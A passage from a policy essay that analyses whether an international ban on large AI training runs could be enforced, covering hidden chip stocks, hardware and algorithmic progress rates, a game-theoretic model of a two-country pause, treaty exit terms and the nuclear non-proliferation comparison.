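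A treaty would also have far less room for error than an export control, which can serve its purpose if it leaves China with many fewer chips than it wants. If the 115,000 smuggled chips were each as fast as an H100, 0.1% of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over three months.

### Chips and research that would escape

The largest gap is the stock of chips made before the rules. Estimates cited by Baker and colleagues put Nvidia's shipments of H100s in 2023 and 2024 at two million or more. If 1 percent of two million went unregistered, those 20,000 chips could together complete a prohibited run in about 14 hours. Monitoring only new chips would not solve this, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Inspectors would find many of them through sales records from the past few years, but not smuggled ones. The hidden stock would also shrink over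 time, because AI chips usually remain in service for only a few years and a violator would struggle to replace them if inspectors controlled the factories.

A violator could also spread a training run over many small sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,008 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. If the chips worked together as well as they would in a single building, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. If slow connections cut their speed by nine-tenths, they would need about four months. The draft treaty forbids such a network, but no single site would stand out by its size or power use. Harack and colleagues assume that this kind of training will work well, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers too. Baker and colleagues expect site inspectors to struggle with it, and would rely more on informants and on tracing chips from the factory.

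Some powerful hardware is hard to bring into the system for other reasons. The best graphics cards for video games are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, and shops sell them to anyone. Intelligence agencies and armies may refuse to let foreigners inspect their computers. The draft treaty offers them less intrusive checks, with more automation and fewer visitors, but rival governments might see sites with lighter checks as a convenient place to hide a violation.

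Finally, some dangerous research needs no more chips than the treaty lets anyone keep. About half of the methods in Barnett's study would have required only eight H100s, and the legal limit is 16. Sixteen H100s also have enough memory for a model with about a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, so a small group could run most of the large models that are free to download. The group could build a self-improving program like the Darwin Gödel Machine around one of these models without having to declare any chips.

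## How progress in hardware and algorithms weakens a restriction

The skeptic's third premise, that progress keeps lowering the resources a violator needs, makes the case against enforcement urgent, because a ban that works this year might fail in five years. Yudkowsky jokingly described this as a "Moore's law of mad science," under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

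Taken literally, the joke describes a slow decline in the IQ threshold. If the threshold were 160 today, about one person in 32,000 would meet it. Fifteen years later it would be 150, and about one in 2,300 would meet it. The number of dangerous people would grow by about 19 percent a year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several times over in the same period. The joke also presents the decline as a law of nature, but it comes from chip factories and researchers, and governments can restrict both.

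### Three kinds of hardware progress

Skeptics usually speak of "better hardware" as one trend. It is at least three, and each helps a different kind of violator.

A group that can hide only a certain number of chips can do more computing as each chip gets faster. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, finds that chip speed in the common 16-bit number format has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI gives no margin of error for this figure. Nvidia's B300, released in August 2025, fits the trend, since it is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 from three years earlier.

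Price-performance determines how much computing power a group with a fixed budget can buy. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use manufacturers' specified speeds, which real workloads seldom reach.

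A larger total stock of chips helps anyone who acquires them by theft, smuggling or false paperwork, because the stock is harder to count and the same small share of it amounts to more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

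Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running. The estimates behind such totals are uncertain, since most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two and the database does not subtract retired chips. If violators had obtained one in every 20,000 chips sold, they would have had about 1,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *AI chips*. After two more years of growth at that rate, the same share would give violators nearly 7,000.

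Counts of operations may also understate how much newer chips help automated research. In the same year, capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about twenty. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, or fallen by a factor of 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. An earlier study of image classifiers found a halving time of 9 months, with an even wider interval.

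*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar figures. Researchers calculated a factor of 3 a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei estimated a factor of about 4, which he described as a guess.

Later estimates tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to compare models that had no test in common. They describe their estimates of algorithmic progress as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor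 of ten. A factor of 6 a year would be compatible with this range and with the upper end of the 2024 interval.

The highest figures come from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. Its median result is a factor of 16 a year, and the author expects about 20 for the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Catch-up progress is the right quantity for a violator who wants to copy a leading system, but it is hard to measure. A commenter on the post found a factor of 16 to 26 reasonable for the cost of reaching a given test score, but thought it overstated catch-up progress itself. For example, developers can raise a small model's scores by training it on a larger model's answers, which only works if somebody has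 built the larger model.

Epoch AI suspects that most of this progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on research into training methods would leave most of it unrestricted unless the ban also covered work on data.

The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which takes one H100 about 25 seconds, algorithms may have improved by a factor of only 20 in ten years, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to hardware. For large models, the 2024 study implies a factor of 22,000 in a decade, more than six times what Gundlach and colleagues could account for. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied 72 percent of the gain they measured. A yearly average therefore hides a few large jumps. Progress could be slow for a decade if nothing comparable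 to the transformer is discovered, or a single discovery could bring several years of progress at once.

### How long until 1,000 chips are enough

These rates make it possible to estimate when a small group could do what only a large company can do today. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes *C* operations to train with today's methods. A group has *N* chips of speed *s*, uses a fraction *u* of that speed, and trains for *T* seconds. It can then perform *N* × *s* × *u* × *T* operations. After *t* years its chips are *h*ᵗ times as fast, where *h* is the yearly factor for hardware, and the training needs only *C* / *a*ᵗ operations, where *a* is the yearly factor for algorithms. The group succeeds when

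*N* × *s* × *u* × *T* × *h*ᵗ = *C* / *a*ᵗ

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C* / (*N* × *s* × *u* × *T*)) / ln(*a* × *h*)

Nobody knows the true value of *C*. Take 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level at which the Sanders and Casar bill would pause development. Let the group have 1,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and let it use 40 percent of that speed for 100 days. The calculation then goes as follows:

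1. The group can perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. It needs about 29 times as many. The natural logarithm of 29 is about 3.37.
3. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by Epoch AI's 1.36, the two together improve by 4.08, whose logarithm is about 1.41.
4. Dividing 3.37 by 1.41 gives 2.4 years.

The group would need 10.9 years if only chips kept improving, and 3.1 years if only algorithms did. If neither improved, it would never succeed with 1,000 chips in 100 days.

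A thousand chips is a modest number. They would have cost about $26 million in 2025. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand at a time for weeks or months, sometimes at a few days' notice.

The table gives the number of years for other rates of progress, with a column for each of three limits on the group. The first column applies if inspectors can hold the group to a fixed amount of computing power. The draft treaty limits undeclared clusters this way, because it counts a faster chip as more than one H100-equivalent. The second applies if the group can hide only 1,000 chips but can replace them with newer ones, and the third if it can spend only a fixed sum.

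| Yearly factor for algorithms | Fixed computing power (*h* = 1) | Fixed number of chips (*h* = 1.36) | Fixed budget (*h* = 1.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | Never | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Algorithms matter more than hardware. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, a government would gain about eight months by freezing chip speeds, but eight and a half years by freezing algorithms and letting chips improve. If the true factor is 16 or more, hardware makes almost no difference to the result.

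Skeptics usually argue that better chips will put the research within everyone's reach. That argument relies on hardware progress, which is slower than algorithmic progress, and it assumes that both would continue at their current pace under a ban. A restriction that covered only large training runs would let both continue, and within a few years the skeptics would be right that it could not be enforced.

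The estimate is rough in other ways. A capability that needed ten times as much compute would take the group another 1.6 years at the first set of rates, or another 7.5 years if algorithms were frozen. A real project would also need chips for experiments and failed runs, so 1,000 chips would probably take longer than the table shows. But a smuggling network that kept a constant share of the world's growing stock would need only about 3.5 years, less than in any column with frozen algorithms.

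Legal limits on training have the same weakness. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, then in about 4.2 years a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run today. At a factor of 20 a year, it would take a year and a half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows the parties to change the ceiling, but they would have to lower it repeatedly to keep it equally strict.

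### The case for restricting research early

MIRI proposes restricting the research as well, before powerful AI can be trained on ordinary computers. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer made it practical to train useful language models on specialized commercial chips, and another such paper might make consumer hardware sufficient. Governments would then need much more onerous controls, which would fail sooner. Nobody knows whether AI is one breakthrough or five away from being able to build smarter AI.

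The formula gives a rough idea of the time available. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is about a third as fast as an H100. Running for a year at 40 percent of its speed, it would perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/24,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the example. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.36, a card of the same class would be fast enough in about seven years. If algorithms stopped improving, it would take 33 years. Both figures are probably too low, because a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. But connecting several cards, or a breakthrough of the kind MIRI fears, could shorten the time.

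How much a research ban would slow progress in algorithms depends on how many people obeyed it. If research effort fell to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, as Scher guessed, and the rate of progress varied with the square root of effort, yearly improvement would fall from a factor of 3 to between about 1.12 and 1.4. The group with 1,000 chips and no access to newer ones would then need between about ten and thirty years. The book's website gives a more optimistic estimate, suggesting that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, and that the police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. It offers no evidence for the figure, and it acknowledges that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private.

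Even a weaker measure might slow algorithmic progress, because the present rate depends on a rapidly growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate, based on OpenAI's staff numbers since late 2022, that AI companies almost double their headcount each year. If they stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly. Automated research would speed up progress. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly factor would rise from 3 to 9, and the 2.4 years in the first example would fall to 1.3. A research ban is therefore more useful before that acceleration.

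Algorithms are improving faster than hardware, and their progress is also harder to police. Inspectors can count chips, but Barnett's study suggests that many new methods need only a cluster too small to find. However, the two trends are connected, which helps enforcement. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study of LSTMs and transformers, suggests in its summary that much apparent progress in algorithms may result from growing compute, since the most valuable methods bring gains only in large runs. If so, a limit on the size of training runs would also reduce the yearly factor for algorithms, and freezing hardware would gain more than the eight months in the table.

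That relief is limited because a violator can still use every method published before the ban. Their benefit depends on having a large cluster, so the problem is again the number of hidden chips.

### Whether chip progress can be stopped

Governments could stop most chip progress more easily than research on algorithms, because so few factories can make the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years from the first investment to full production. Upgrading an existing one takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for equipment, largely from ASML. A government that lost access to foreign factories could not replace them quickly or without attracting attention. Progress in chips and algorithms has a partial parallel in uranium enrichment, which better centrifuges made cheaper and easier to hide.

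The factories could stay open and keep making existing designs, since speed per chip would then not increase. Performance per dollar would still rise slowly as prices fell. In constant dollars, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 8 percent a year. At that rate, and with algorithms frozen, the group with a fixed budget would need about 41 years.

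China is the main complication. Huawei's Ascend 920, which Epoch AI dates to October 2025, is slightly slower than Nvidia's H100 from September 2022. A freeze that covered only Nvidia and TSMC would leave Chinese manufacturers, which are about three years behind, free to keep improving their chips and catch up with the frozen designs. China still has comparatively little computing power. According to Epoch AI, about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, against 72 percent in the United States. But a single Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American data center and a hundred times that of the group in the example. A freeze would need China's agreement, as would the rest of the treaty.

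A freeze would also be hard to limit to AI chips. The factories that make them also make processors for phones, cars and game consoles, and better manufacturing methods improve all of these products. If governments allowed manufacturing to keep improving, gaming cards would eventually overtake the frozen AI chips. If they stopped it, the whole electronics industry would bear the cost, and far more companies and voters would oppose the restriction. Governments could compromise by capping the speed and memory of any single chip, but a violator could still buy more chips.

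### Models that trail the leaders

People who expect a ban to fail often point to how quickly other companies catch up with the best models. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the leaders gain 0.55 points a year, or about four months of progress. The draft treaty assumes that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining others, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

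Open models and models that run on a home computer also trail the leading models, but their lag is weaker evidence about enforcement than it seems, because the home user only runs a model that a developer with a large cluster has already trained and chosen to give away. One RTX 4090, at 40 percent of its full speed, would need about 960 years to repeat the training of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

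A ban on large training runs would therefore cut off the supply of new models for home use. Hobbyists could keep improving the models already in circulation with better tools and a little further training, sometimes substantially, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. But they could no longer expect a new model every few months from a company that had spent millions of dollars on it. The lag matters most because it limits how long the agreement can be delayed, since each month adds more capable models to those that anyone can download.

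### What happens when a restriction ends

A restriction might also cause problems later. If chip production continued during a pause, developers could use all the new chips as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then improve much faster than it would have without the pause. People who write about AI risk call this a hardware overhang. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a version of this in a pause between two rival countries. In the model, compute keeps growing while development stops, so each country reaches later levels of capability with more compute than it would have had without the pause.

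The overhang could be large. If total capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would be about 119 times as large after a five-year pause. Gan assumes a doubling every six months, which would make it about 1,000 times as large. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. A 119-fold increase would equal about three years of that growth, and all of it would be available as soon as the pause ended.

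The stock would probably grow more slowly than that. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models, and many would cancel orders if they couldn't train them. Old chips also wear out or become too expensive to run. But demand for running existing models might keep orders high. Epoch AI estimates that three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. When a pause ended, these laboratories could rent or buy some of the rest, even if nobody had built any more.

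Governments can reduce the overhang by limiting chip production during the pause, as the draft treaty would allow, or by raising the permitted size of training runs gradually afterward. If the limit on training runs rose by no more than a factor of 5 a year, for instance, developers could not use three years of growth at once, however many chips they owned. A gradual increase only works if the agreement ends as planned. If the agreement collapsed because one party withdrew, every government would have a reason to immediately use all of its chips and any methods its researchers had discovered but not published. A limit on production would still help, because it would have kept the stock of chips small.

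## How much time there is to answer a secret violation

In the earlier example, governments had a response window of nine months to stop a covert project after inspectors found it. The example assumed that every such project takes equally long. But a project that starts two years into a ban may have far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and so finish sooner. The response window can therefore shrink every month even while everyone obeys the rules.

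### A pause between two countries

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this problem for two rival countries. They agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue their safety research. The pause begins when the leading country has a system that can automate the engineering work of AI research and the following country is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader stays paused until it finds out.

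The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month:

monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, and the follower's last gains come mostly from its own slow research. As a result, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

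Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so the follower's research speed doubles each year. A secret program that begins later therefore closes the same gap faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months for a program that begins at the start of the pause to 8.61 months for one that begins a year later and 5.74 months for one that begins two years later.

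Gan's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart its own program. This window is longer than the one in the earlier example because it includes the time inspectors take to find the violation.

### What monitoring can cost

Whether the agreement lasts depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival restarts its own program in time, both countries are racing again and get 1.0 each.

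Cheating stops being attractive when its average payoff is no higher than 2.5. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, that requires

(1 − *p*) × 3.2 + *p* × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

so *p* must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors who make an average of *m* findings a month, over a window of *w* months, reach that level when *m* is at least 0.383 / *w*. If the window halves, they must work at twice the rate.

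Monitoring takes 27 × *m* points from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains when both pause instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain from cooperating |
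|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The time available to answer a secret violation reaches its critical length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Cheaper monitoring makes the biggest difference. At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends. At double the cost, the countries would never sign. If slow decisions mean the leader needs two months to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

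The countries can also extend the agreement by making it more valuable. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, a catastrophe becomes less likely while both comply. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 points, which makes cheating less tempting, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on invented numbers. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. He says that the values he assigns to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. His main result, that the window keeps shrinking if compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, is more robust than the dates.

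Some of the model's assumptions look optimistic. The follower's own research runs only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. By Epoch AI's estimate, China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, which under the model's square-root rule would support research at about 37 percent of the leader's speed. Gan's results for followers at 27 and 42 percent of the leader's speed give last workable dates of month 8.0 and month 2.5, so the date for a follower like China would fall between them. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at the standard cost the two countries would never sign an agreement.

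The main example also keeps the leader's window fixed at 12 months, but a leader that cheats would benefit from growing compute too. If its window also shrinks, and a year's worth of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The payoffs are based on a fairly low estimate of the danger, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the underlying scenario the chance is 80 percent, and Gan finds that a leader who believed this would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Greater fear of AI can therefore make a threat to resume development less believable, even though it makes a pause more valuable.

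A different penalty could avoid this problem. The model's only response to a violation is to restart the race, but governments could also impose sanctions or seize chips. If getting caught left the cheat with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would drop from 6.89 months to about 4.4.

Gan's model also leaves out the important risk that inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets, and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. He cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. On the other hand, he leaves out the possibility that governments renew the agreement repeatedly, which could discourage cheating, since a violation would put future cooperation at risk.

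For people who fear that a single violation could be fatal, the most worrying part of the model is how little detection it requires. A 32 percent chance of getting caught would deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. To hold a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 points on monitoring. That is more than three times what it gains from cooperating, so the agreement can discourage violations but cannot reliably stop one.

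### If chip production stops too

Gan's window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on chip production would stop it from shrinking. With the follower's compute fixed, his equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as the freeze lasts.

Better algorithms could still shorten the time to respond. The model has no separate term for them, but it can be roughly extended by counting an algorithm that halves the compute a project needs as a doubling of the project's chips. The table combines the yearly growth rates from the previous section with Gan's other inputs, and assumes a pause long enough for the dates to apply.

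| During the pause | Yearly growth in effective compute | Last month when cooperation is workable |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both improve | 12 times | About 9 |
| Only computing power grows (Gan's example) | 4 times | 18.9 |
| Only algorithms improve, at their present pace | 3 times | About 25 |
| Chips are frozen and most researchers obey a research ban | 1.12 to 1.4 times | About 90 to 280 |
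| Neither improves | None | No limit |

A chip freeze alone gives a little over two years in total, while a freeze combined with a research ban could give between about 7 and 23. The upper figures rely on Scher's informal guess about how many researchers would obey the ban, and forecasts of a rivalry between two governments are not very reliable that far ahead. A freeze would not make an agreement between equals work either, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would still catch up in about five months. Such an agreement would need cheaper monitoring or harsher penalties.

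### How a restriction would end

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the strongest supporters of a ban, say it cannot last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they expect researchers to find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or a rogue group to get around the rules. They think permanent enforcement would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities," and they would oppose it even if it didn't, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to become whatever they wish.

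They would use the time to make people smarter. They think that if a ban lasted several decades, biotechnology could produce researchers able to build a safe superintelligence on the first attempt. The ban would then have to last until the biotechnology was ready, and nobody knows how long that would take. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a co-author of the scenario raised another problem. The enhanced people might themselves race to build superintelligence, and get there faster because they were smarter.

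A government may also want to leave a treaty early. Under the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is separate from MIRI's 2025 draft, a country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Article XV would require it to spend that year giving up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or making them permanently unusable. Other countries could still act against it afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would keep withdrawal from becoming a legal way to break out, but some governments might refuse to sign because the terms leave them very little freedom to change their minds.

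Few people have studied what should end an AI agreement when it goes well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how comparable treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the climate. None specifies an achievement that would end it. They mainly regulate how an unhappy member can leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, let any member leave after a minimum term of about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan eventually did so.

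Finke considers seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. He rates a fixed expiry date high on clarity and precedent, but the date arrives whether or not AI has become safe, and developers can spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but someone who wants the limits to stay could cause an accident, and a good record with restricted systems proves little about stronger ones. A single international AI project would reduce competition, but if relaxing the limits required a certain country to join, that country could keep them in force by staying out. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the only condition he rates high on accuracy, but experts disagree on how much progress is enough.

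He therefore recommends postponing that decision. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

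This schedule has two weaknesses. Finke assumes a cap on compute alone. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, the cap would be about 240 times weaker after five years, perhaps before anyone had agreed on how to relax it. The extension also requires agreement, so a country that wanted the limits to end could refuse to agree.

Finke bases the short notice period on the fastest that a leading AI data center has been built so far, about four months, because members might need to react quickly if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But a member that wanted to break out could use the same clause, and its rivals would have only four months to prepare.

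### Plan A's five-year pause

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes an agreement with a planned ending. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI advance under joint supervision, pause development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as saying that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

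Plan A would still allow automated AI research. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would spend the pause working out how to make more capable systems safe. They would run in guarded data centers audited by both countries, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. The ban would apply to secret or unsupervised self-improvement and to any system above the agreed ceiling.

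Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons against a long pause. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let scattered small computers train a dangerous system. And inspectors would probably miss some chips. The team thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

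In that last estimate, a secret project would be slow because it would have to do years of research with a small share of the world's compute. It could still have enough chips for a large training run. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a commenter gives the median estimate for a secret Chinese project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. At the speed used earlier for an H100, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. The *Plan A* team's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes rapid AI self-improvement six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If that rule extends to 1.5 percent of the compute, progress that would otherwise take one year would take about 26 years, or about 10 at the low end of the interval.

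Gan's follower needs only months, mainly because it just has to close a six-month gap with help from the leader's knowledge, whereas the secret project in Plan A has to reach a decisive advantage by itself. Catching up may not give the follower a decisive advantage. In Gan's own simulation, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches AI that outperforms human scientists in every field before the follower does. Governments have months to respond if the danger is a temporary lead that a country could use to attack its rival, but they may have years if the danger is only superintelligence.

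By Gan's test, a five-year pause is too long unless the terms improve. He also tried a six-year pause with slower AI progress, and cooperation still ended at month 19.1, or month 27.8 with matched safety research. Plan A could do better if auditors could reliably keep the growing stock of chips out of secret programs. It lets computing power grow but holds back algorithmic progress, because algorithms, unlike supervised chips, can leak to a hidden project.

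The larger stock of chips would also mean a larger hardware overhang if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder." The AI Futures Project suggests a version that would limit chips instead and says it would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the scenario's announcement thought heavy limits on compute supply alone might provide 15 to 30 years, even with some progress in algorithms, but gave no calculation.

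Either version would reduce safety research somewhat, because fewer chips would mean fewer AI systems working on it during the pause. How long the pause can safely last also depends on how often such agreements break down, a question the AI Futures Project says still needs serious research.

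## The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

Since the 1960s, engineers have been able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a building the size of a school cafeteria. The skeptic's last premise, that nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large plants but AI research offers them nothing comparable, is therefore out of date about the plants. There are still only nine nuclear-armed states despite this change, which makes the nuclear record the best available evidence on whether a restriction can survive a large improvement in hardware. The record is hard to interpret because many governments had reasons unrelated to inspectors for not building the bomb.

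### The 1968 treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between the five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and everyone else. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept permanent inspection. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five will work toward disarmament. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) says that none of the five has disarmed and that many states now consider the arrangement unfair.

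Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance much as auditors check a company's books. Each state declares all its nuclear material and where it is. At each site the inspectors then calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Nuclear inspectors weigh and sample the material themselves and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is rarely zero, because no measurement is perfect. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1 percent measurement error, 80 kilograms could disappear without anyone being sure.

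The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly what a state needs for its first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the 80 kilograms would be enough for ten bombs. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is a month for material that is nearly ready for a bomb, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. As Wood and colleagues explain, inspections cannot physically stop a state, so they are supposed to deter it by detecting a diversion early enough for other governments to respond, which is also how most AI proposals would work.

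The main supplier countries added a second layer of controls after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment and materials that they will sell only under conditions such as inspection.

The original inspections concentrated on the sites a state had declared, which left a serious gap. Iraq, a treaty member, admitted inspectors to those sites while secretly trying several ways to enrich uranium, and the full extent of its program became known only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also report activities such as centrifuge manufacturing, and inspectors can visit undeclared places on as little as 24 hours' notice and take swabs for traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary,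 and about 140 states have it in force.

### What the inspectors caught and missed

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four when he spoke. In 2026 there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

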